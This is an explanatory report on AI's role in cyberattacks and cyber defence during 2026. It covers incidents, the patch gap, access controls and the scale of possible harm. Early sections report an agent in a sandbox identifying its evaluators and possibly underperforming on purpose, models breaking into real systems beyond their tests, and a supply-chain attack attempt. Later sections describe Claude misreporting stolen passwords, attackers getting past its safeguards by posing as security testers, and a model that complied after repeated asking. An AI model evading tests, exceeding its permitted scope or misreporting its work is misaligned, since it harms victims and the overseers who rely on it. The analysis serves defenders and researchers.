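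Zero Energy shows how hard it can be to distinguish a legitimate solution from one that exploits a flaw in the test. AISI planted no route, so it had no official solution to compare with a model's. The faulty router was a mistake by the people who built the range, but real networks are full of similar mistakes, and finding them is a large part of an attacker's job.

A model may also work out where it is. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can see and do. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history. An agent that can do this might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low. It might also take more risks than it would elsewhere because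 it assumes that nothing in a test is real.

### When tests reached real systems

Several tests in the summer of 2026 accidentally produced evidence of AI models hacking outside the laboratory. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that an OpenAI system trained to probe for vulnerabilities hacked another company on its own. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin.

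AISI also had an incident during a routine evaluation, when AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

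These were real systems that nobody had prepared for a test, so the intrusions are better evidence than results from any test range that hacking skills carry over to the outside world. They are poor evidence about well-defended targets, since most of the models got in by basic means. The success rate is also unknown, because the reports describe only the systems that models entered, not any they failed to enter. And no criminal was choosing the targets or correcting the models' mistakes, as someone who meant to cause harm could have done.

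## What attacks have people carried out with AI?

Criminals and governments have mostly used AI to help with fraud, theft and spying, but during 2026 they increasingly had it carry out parts of their attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 for which a published report states or credibly suggests that the attackers used AI.

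| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

In the other 197 cases AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning an executive's voice for a fraudulent call. The compilers judge that AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 92 cases in the right-hand column.

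They also grade the evidence that attackers used AI. A case is "confirmed" (146 cases) if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has direct evidence, such as the company's own records or malware that calls a language model. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own boast. A case can get a high grade even if AI made little difference. All five entries for February 2024 are confirmed, but they concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT only as an assistant.

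The compilers warn that they count published reports rather than attacks. An attack enters the list only if somebody notices it, recognises the use of AI and publishes an account. If attackers carried out 10,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years, and the share published rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, the count would rise from 80 to 180 with no increase in attacks. The entries also differ greatly in size, since a spying campaign against dozens of organisations and a single fake phone call each count as one.

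Greater attention could therefore explain some of the growth in 2026. AI did attack work in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. Greater attention is less likely to explain all of that change, although autonomous attacks are more newsworthy. Most entries also depend on a single organisation's account, and only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers.

### Chinese spies and Claude

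The best-known case of AI carrying out most of a cyberattack is a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, against dozens of targets. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports on harm involving AI), the group gained access to some of them, including major technology corporations and government agencies.

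The attackers built a framework that let Claude carry out intrusions. They got past its safeguards partly by pretending to be security professionals testing a client's defences. Claude looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them on live systems and did much of the work that follows a break-in, such as collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Anthropic said that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It also acknowledged that Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

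Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent automation is a share of hacking tasks, which are not equally important. An attacker could automate most of them and still make the main decisions, such as whom to target and which systems to break into. Ars Technica reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic about the campaign's significance. Anthropic had the best evidence because its own servers had processed the attackers' requests, but outsiders could not check those records. Its interests were also mixed, since disclosing the campaign advertised Claude's abilities but meant admitting that spies had used it for some time before anyone stopped them.

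### Scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and three other US agencies warned that hackers were preparing to attack machinery. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns programmable logic controllers made by the German company Siemens. The most heavily targeted American users were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

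The hackers, whom the agencies did not name, used ordinary internet scanning services to find controllers that anyone could reach online. They had AI write scripts from public information about the controllers and their known vulnerabilities. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program while looking like legitimate monitoring tools. Some of the controllers still had default login settings or hardly any protection.

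The agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies described no damage from the scripts and did not explain how they knew that AI had written them. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers want to use AI for this purpose, but weaker evidence of what AI has achieved. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and predicted that the second half would require few resources, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). His prediction seems too confident, because causing a particular accident still requires knowledge of the plant.

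Two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions through such controllers, allegedly by Iranian hackers. In some towns the intruders affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The agencies did not say whether the same people produced the AI-generated scripts. Specialists interviewed by Sabin (2026) for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* thought AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to enter these systems but had not fundamentally changed how they did it. Someone who might once have had to obtain a controller or work through its manuals could now ask a model.

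### Iranian attacks on infrastructure

In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian hacking group that had used ChatGPT to look up default controller passwords and draft scripts. Two years later, the group appeared to be running AI tools on its own servers. Recorded Future, a company that sells information about hackers, found a program there that connects to several AI models, as well as chat software for Persian speakers. It also saw traffic between the group's servers and servers that host Claude, but it did not confirm any specific misuse, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). Other Iranian operators have used ChatGPT to write propaganda.

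The most damaging attack linked to Iran took place in France on 11 and 12 October 2026, when attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops. The changes started fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth an estimated tens of millions of euros. In November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers is probably part of the same unit.

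Nobody has shown that AI contributed to the attack on the shops. *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that Recorded Future had neither determined whether AI played a role nor independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks. The case for AI's involvement rests on what it could have done. Claroty, a company that protects industrial equipment, used AI to recreate six months of its own research on one of the affected brands in 28 minutes, for about $6. The experiment shows that attackers could now learn about such equipment cheaply, although repeating research is easier than doing it for the first time. An Israeli investigator also told the American broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration controls.

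A simpler explanation for the rise in Iranian attacks is that Iran was at war with the United States. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was. The group's methods also leave limited room for AI to be decisive. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, traces how the group went from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls in the United States and Britain. Unit 42 found that the attacks relied on controllers and other equipment being reachable from the internet. Disconnecting this equipment would have blocked that route, whether or not the attackers used AI.

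### Artex and the European Commission

Artex is a free program that turns a language model into a hacking agent. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the program's agents work out the commands and run them. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing networks. After criminals misused it, he denied responsibility and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub, but copies and a commercial version remained available. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI found attackers mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models that had no noticeable safeguards against requests presented as security testing.

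According to the FBI, some intrusions using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In one campaign, thieves took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers who had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts, according to an FBI alert reprinted by the Salina Post as *FBI warning* (2026). Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal access keys for AI models and then using those keys to run the search for more, so the victims in effect paid for the attacks.

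The attack on the European Commission was the first AI-enabled cyberattack that the European Union had reported. The Commission detected it on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico reported it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor the attackers. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as Artex, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026).

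The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission caused some of this disruption itself by taking several services offline to protect them. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and that he knew of no ransom demand. The Commission did notify some affected individuals. A month after the attack, The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) described the full extent of the damage as unclear.

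The Commission has not publicly said which steps the AI took and which the attackers took themselves. If they used Artex, the program probably searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them after someone set the goal, since that is how it works. Attackers could also breach the Commission by other routes. It had already disclosed two breaches in 2026, one in January involving software from the company Ivanti and one in March in its cloud systems.

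Artex spread quickly after Li removed it. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running the program on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites researchers who identified 8,427 of its control panels by internet address and found that nine-tenths of them first appeared after the removal. These are counts of installations, and some presumably belong to people testing their own networks or trying the program once. About one in six of the servers Recorded Future saw stayed up for a full 30 days. A count by address may also include the same user more than once.

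### The rise seen from Britain

Earlier in 2026 the NCSC warned that AI was making attackers more likely to exploit flaws on a large scale, The Record reported. On 24 November the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin writes that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents and that Artex was the program receiving the most attention. The NCSC named five similar programs and expected individual tools to appear and fall out of use.

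None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The NCSC wrote that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but also called them "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true if the tools let an attacker do more in a week without doing anything new. The agency attributed the change to freely available attack programs, combined with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It thought standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

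The timing supports this explanation, because the rise began within about two months of Artex's release. Better recognition of AI attacks may also have contributed. A phishing email written with AI usually looks like any other email, while Artex's traffic can contain the program's name. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists the word "artex" in network requests and file names as one sign of the program. Defenders who know these signs will identify attacks that they would previously have blamed on an ordinary hacker. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" but published no figures for it, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether attacks rose by a quarter or tenfold.

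American officials gave a similar account. The FBI said campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies targeted or the people responsible.

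### How far to trust these reports

Many of the organisations that investigate these attacks also sell protection against them. Recorded Future, Claroty, Frenos and Unit 42's parent company all gain customers if the threat looks serious. Recorded Future also owns The Record, the news outlet that published Martin's and Greig's reports. This may influence which findings become news, because a security company has little reason to publicise an investigation in which AI turned out to be irrelevant. Government agencies have less commercial interest, but they issue warnings to make people act, which also favours alarming cases. These incentives don't make the findings false, and Recorded Future was careful to separate what it had seen from what it suspected.

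Investigators can detect attackers' use of AI in several ways, some much more reliable than others. An AI company can read what a customer asked its model to do. Researchers can sometimes recover similar records from an attacker's server. On one Artex server that its operator had left open, they found transcripts in which the agent ran about 7,000 commands and recorded 54 findings. Traffic to a server that hosts an AI model, as in the Iranian case, shows only that someone may have used the model, possibly for something unrelated to an attack.

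Code style is weaker evidence of AI use than an AI company's records. In May 2026 Google stopped a criminal group that planned to use a zero-day exploit against a widely used system administration tool. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident monitor, treats AI's role as confirmed by signs such as textbook-like explanatory notes in the exploit. Language models tend to write such notes, but so do some programmers, and criminals can delete them. Such signs also can't show whether a model discovered the flaw or only wrote the exploit for a flaw the criminals had found.

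These methods detect some kinds of attacker more easily than others. American AI companies can catch people who misuse the companies' own models, but not those who run open-weight ones. Researchers who search for exposed servers find only the operators who failed to secure them. Public evidence therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers relative to skilled ones. People can also overcount AI attacks by blaming AI for events that happened at a suggestive time. The FBI published its Artex alert in November 2026, just as outages hit Microsoft, air traffic and several American banks. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?* that officials linked none of these outages to Artex.

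It is harder still to know whether AI made an attack worse, because nobody can rerun the attack without it. The closest comparison comes from a Chinese hacker whose autonomous attacks using the DeepSeek model failed at login barriers, while the same person's manual attacks stole data, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). This is only one hacker, and the two sets of targets may have differed. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the technology company Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that the result depended heavily on the user's existing skill. Novices produced malicious tools of limited use, while experts built very sophisticated ones.

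Few of the four main cases have clear evidence of both harm and AI's role. Anthropic documented Claude's role in detail, but the public knows little about what the spies took. The attack on French shops did obvious damage, but AI may have had nothing to do with it. The Commission confirmed both the use of AI and the disruption, but didn't explain how much of the disruption AI caused.

AI probably made the clearest difference to attacks that would otherwise not have been worth the effort. The FBI found that Artex was good at breaking into systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services that a company has half forgotten.

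## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models, so a better model does not automatically favour either side. During 2026, AI made finding flaws much cheaper, which helps both. It did far less to speed up installing fixes, and attackers benefit from that delay. Which side gains more therefore depends heavily on how quickly an organisation can fix its own systems.

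### The case for attackers

An attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders can fix many flaws without becoming much safer. Suppose a program contains 50 flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 99.5 percent. If the developers fix 40 of the flaws, it falls only to 65 percent, and they have to fix 48 to bring it below 20 percent.

Many organisations also keep using old products that their makers no longer patch, because replacements cost money. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained of decades of "doing tech on the cheap" when he launched the agency's annual review in November 2026. A new way of finding flaws in these products mainly helps attackers, because the flaws will never be patched.

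Even where a patch exists, somebody has to agree to install it. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical, while defenders' are all political. He points out that an attacker mostly needs to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection. A defender may need money to replace an ageing server, a time when the server can go offline for patching, or approval for a firewall change that might break something. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, concludes that no AI product will get a change request approved.

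Chismon adds that attacks suit automation because the attacker can easily see whether the exploit worked or the malware contacted its owner. Defenders often lack such a signal, since a quiet week may mean only that nobody noticed the intruder. A failed exploit also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop its sales. Martin reports that Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

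This is a good argument against letting AI agents run a live network's defences unsupervised. It applies less to defensive work done outside the live network, such as checking code before release. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, disconnecting one office laptop affects one person and is easy to undo, while rewriting a hospital's firewall rules could interrupt care.

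### The case for defenders

Six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC's annual review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", provided they invest in using it. Defenders own the network, so they can put sensors where they like, change its design and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker has to get through several stages unnoticed, so a defender may need only one good alarm. If an intrusion takes 20 steps, and each has a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the defender will catch it 88 percent of the time. Many small organisations, however, have nobody watching for alarms.

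Software makers have further advantages. They have the source code, whereas attackers often have only the finished product, which is harder to analyse. (With open-source software, both sides can read the code.) Makers can also get early access to new AI models. Once they fix a flaw, attackers have to find another to attack any machine that has installed the fix.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint project with the NCSC, describes three uses of AI for defenders: making systems harder to attack (hardening), detecting and investigating intrusions, and responding automatically. Chismon's objections mostly concern automatic responses. In hardening, a model gets feedback almost as clear as an attacker's, because the exploit should work before the fix and fail after it, while the program still passes its usual tests. Developers can check this on a copy without risking a live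 service.

A British government trial shows how cheaply AI can now find weaknesses in software. Teams across nine government organisations used AI for a month to scan code that departments had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. The most serious weaknesses could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code on a government system. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

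The £32 figure leaves out the staff who checked the results. Other protections had already made some of the findings harmless. The teams found that AI flagged possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. The code was public, so attackers could also have paid for the same search.

In a single month in the autumn of 2026, developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Horne cited the number as evidence that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster. The patches removed less danger than the number suggests, because the kernel's developers label almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability. The number does show that a large project can make repairs at this pace, though phones and servers are safer only once they receive the new version.

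A mathematical proof can rule out an entire type of software flaw, while patching removes known flaws. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step of an argument that a program has some stated property. Such proofs are rare because they take people so long to write. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the labor required, since the automatic check shows at once whether an attempt has succeeded.

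Each proof covers only the property proved. A proof might show that a program never writes outside its own memory when it reads a file below a certain size. It would not cover larger files, other kinds of flaw, or an intruder with a stolen password.

### The patch gap

The patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation, is dangerous because a fix reveals the flaw. Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them. If the new one checks the length of a name before copying it, for example, the old one probably did not. An attacker who notices this can write an exploit and test it privately on the old version. The exploit will then work on many of the unpatched machines. Skilled people have done this by hand for decades, but AI can compare the versions and draft the exploit much faster.

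Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly software flaws were discovered and exploited. Google's researchers thought attackers using AI might find it easier to write exploits for n-days (flaws made public n days ago) than to discover zero-days.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11, so n-days account for more than half of the increase. These counts fit Google's explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show how attackers made their exploits. Attackers used only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Google counted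 22 exploited zero-days in August alone, so attackers may not keep preferring n-days.

More direct evidence came in November, when Google described a system called exploit_agent that it had found on an exposed server. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for any likely flaw, and ran it without human approval. The same server held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites. The operator had clearly broken into something, but the server also held password-guessing tools, so the stolen data does not prove that the AI-written exploits were responsible.

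Many quickly produced exploits fail. On 21 October, developers patched two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of danger, although attackers need only one that works.

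Two flaws in PaperCut's print management software show how quickly widespread attacks can follow disclosure. Attackers were already using the flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations was under way, and it probably also relied on language models. Riley reports that in one of these organisations, the attackers had administrative control of the network within minutes.

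Few organisations patch that quickly. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54 percent of them during the year. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days after disclosure to begin a mass attack and now need four, as in the PaperCut case:

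| Patch installed | Days at risk if attacks begin on day 20 | Days at risk if attacks begin on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Day 32 | 12 | 28 |
| Day 365 | 345 | 361 |

The change matters most to fairly careful organisations. One that patches within two weeks used to be safe and is now at risk for 10 days, while one that waits a year was already at risk for most of that year. The main problem for careless organisations is that cheaper attacks bring more attackers.

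Fast automatic attacks are older than language models, as MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, about two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. It could spread that far without AI because many computers were still unpatched. However, WannaCry's makers had a ready-made exploit that had leaked from the NSA, and AI makes attackers less dependent on such leaks.

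The danger can also begin before a patch is released. Open-source developers often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found such a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a careless hint in a public discussion could help attackers find a flaw before the fix is ready.

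### Limiting access to capable models

AI developers can try to give defenders a head start through a staged release, in which people who maintain important software get a new model before everyone else. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* mentions that Anthropic gave one of its models a limited release so that software developers could fix long-standing bugs. The head start is useful only if maintainers have time to fix the bugs the model finds and their customers install the fixes.

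An AI developer can also restrict some abilities to vetted users, such as security companies that have proved their identity. Large companies can pass these checks easily, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library may not know to apply. A criminal may also get around the checks by stealing an approved account.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone testing their own network asks for much the same help as someone attacking it. The Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 exploited this by posing as security testers. Stricter refusals would stop more attackers but also block more defenders.

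These measures work only while the developer controls the model, so they barely restrain users of open-weight models. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, so the testers asked again until it complied.

Filtering the training data should last longer, because it aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing material on cyberattacks before training begins. However, much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from general ability in programming and planning, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model much worse at ordinary work.

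Even a filter that works may not stop an attacker who can try more than once. Suppose it lowered a model's success rate on a hacking task from 90 to 80 percent. The failure rate would double, which matters to an attacker who has one chance, but an attacker who could make two independent attempts would still succeed at least once 96 percent of the time.

How long a head start lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On individual hacking skills, the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this comparison weaker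 because it is based on fewer tests.

If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the Zero Energy network in November 2026, would appear between about March and June 2027. It might take longer. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large advances that began with Mythos Preview in April.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who can retry could make about 45 attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the better model, and the 45 attempts may be worth more.

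### The transition and the long run

AI may help attackers more for a few years and defenders more after that. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects a "critical window of risk" before developers build AI into the way they write software, eventually making code harder to exploit than ever. As the head of Google Cloud's security products, deSouza has a commercial interest, but the reasoning is sound. Models can find in months the flaws that programmers introduced over decades, and every published fix opens a new patch gap. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

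Defenders' discoveries can help attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Half of the flaws Google thought AI had discovered would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers pointed their AI at the most sensitive software.

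Software makers issued patches at record rates during the summer of 2026, but in late September Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC later reported that a marked rise began that month. The delay fits the idea that defenders had the best tools first, but a few months of data cannot establish this.

In the long run, whether AI favors attackers or defenders depends largely on how many flaws software contains. If flaws are fairly rare, attackers and defenders with similar models will tend to find the same ones, so each fix is likely to remove a flaw that attackers could have used. If flaws are extremely common, the two sides will mostly find different ones, and attackers may still have plenty to use after a thousand fixes. Nobody knows which is true of most software. A good test would be whether each new model keeps finding serious flaws in code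 that earlier models have already searched. Better code will also do little to stop attacks that rely on stolen passwords or deceived employees.

Well-resourced organisations have the best chance of reaching that safer future. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy. Large cloud companies can fix a flaw in their own service for all their customers at once, so a small firm that rents its email from one of them gets the repair without doing anything.

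A small firm or water utility that runs its own old equipment gets no such help. Its managers may not know that a patch exists, or may be unable to stop the machinery to install it. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC argued in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial reason to do so. The British government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause, but that would do little for equipment already in use. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose less of their equipment to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An organisation that cannot patch can still reduce its equipment's exposure to the internet.

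## How much harm could a cyberattack do?

The most expensive known cyberattack, the NotPetya malware of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. Researchers have linked only dozens of deaths to cyberattacks. Insurers have imagined attacks that would cost hundreds of times as much as NotPetya. How much worse an attack could be than those on record depends mostly on how many other systems would fail along with the ones attacked, and on how long repairs would take.

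### The largest losses so far

| Event | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware spread by itself between unpatched Windows computers | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware hidden in a software update destroyed data at companies worldwide | About $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware stopped a company that handles medical payments across the United States | About $3.1 billion to its owner in 2024 |
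| CrowdStrike, July 2024 (an accident) | A faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion to large US companies |

Russian military hackers put the NotPetya malware into an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used. It spread automatically into the networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. It looked like ransomware, but paying could not bring the files back. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, but nobody has published a full account of that estimate. Six large victims, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, disclosed losses that add up to about $2.3 billion.

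The Change Healthcare figure is more certain but covers less. It comes from the company's owner, UnitedHealth, and leaves out the losses of hospitals and doctors who could not bill for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial harm and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. The attackers had entered through a remote-access portal that required only a password.

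CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how much damage a single update can do even without an attacker. Microsoft estimated that it crashed less than 1 percent of Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the computers by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. An attacker who controlled such an update system would probably destroy data as well, and would not withdraw the update.

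The attacks on Ukraine's power grid cost far less than any of these. In December 2015, hackers took over operators' screens at three electricity companies and switched off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, malware sent commands directly to equipment at a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity use for roughly an hour. Both attacks took months of skilled preparation. The costliest attacks disabled ordinary office computers, which are easier to reach and far more numerous.

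### How many people have died?

The best statistical evidence comes from three health economists, Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay. They matched a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared patients at the attacked hospitals with patients at other hospitals over the same period. For patients already in hospital when an attack began, the risk of dying there rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

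Limiting the comparison to patients already admitted makes it fairer, because hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away and so admit a different mix of people. But the estimate leaves out most people under 65 and patients who reached another hospital too late, so the true number of deaths in American hospitals is probably higher. Chance could also have affected the result considerably, because one extra death per 100 patients implies that only about 4,000 to 7,000 patients were exposed.

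Other evidence is mixed. WannaCry led the National Health Service in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, but a later study found no detectable rise in deaths. In Germany in 2020, a woman died after her ambulance had to bypass a Düsseldorf hospital that was under attack, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. The clearest individual case is from London, where King's College Hospital confirmed in June 2025 that a ransomware attack a year earlier had contributed to a patient's death. The attack had disabled Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for several London hospitals, and the patient had waited a long time for a test result.

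A larger cyberattack might kill people by causing a blackout, as accidental blackouts have. The blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, according to one study. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in freezing weather, although some of those people would have died even with the power on. A cyberattack that caused a similar blackout could pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Killing a million people would require a much larger failure, one that left large populations without water, food or medical care for weeks.

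### How one failure becomes many

Shared software changes the worst case much more than the average. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of a serious attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, an average of one hospital is hit each year, and the chance that ten or more are hit is less than one in a million. If all 100 depend on the same program, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance that somebody compromises it, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together, when no neighbouring hospital can take their patients.

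Failures also spread between services. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and mobile phone masts usually have only a few hours of battery power. A hospital can run on its own generator, but it needs fuel deliveries, and the fuel supplier needs working phones and a way to take payment. Each service may have a plan for losing one of the others, but the plans can fail together if they all rely on the same fuel trucks.

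The 2003 blackout began when power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees. A software fault had disabled the control room's alarms, so operators did not realise how serious the problem was. As each line failed, its load moved to others, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. People's decisions can also spread a failure. When ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

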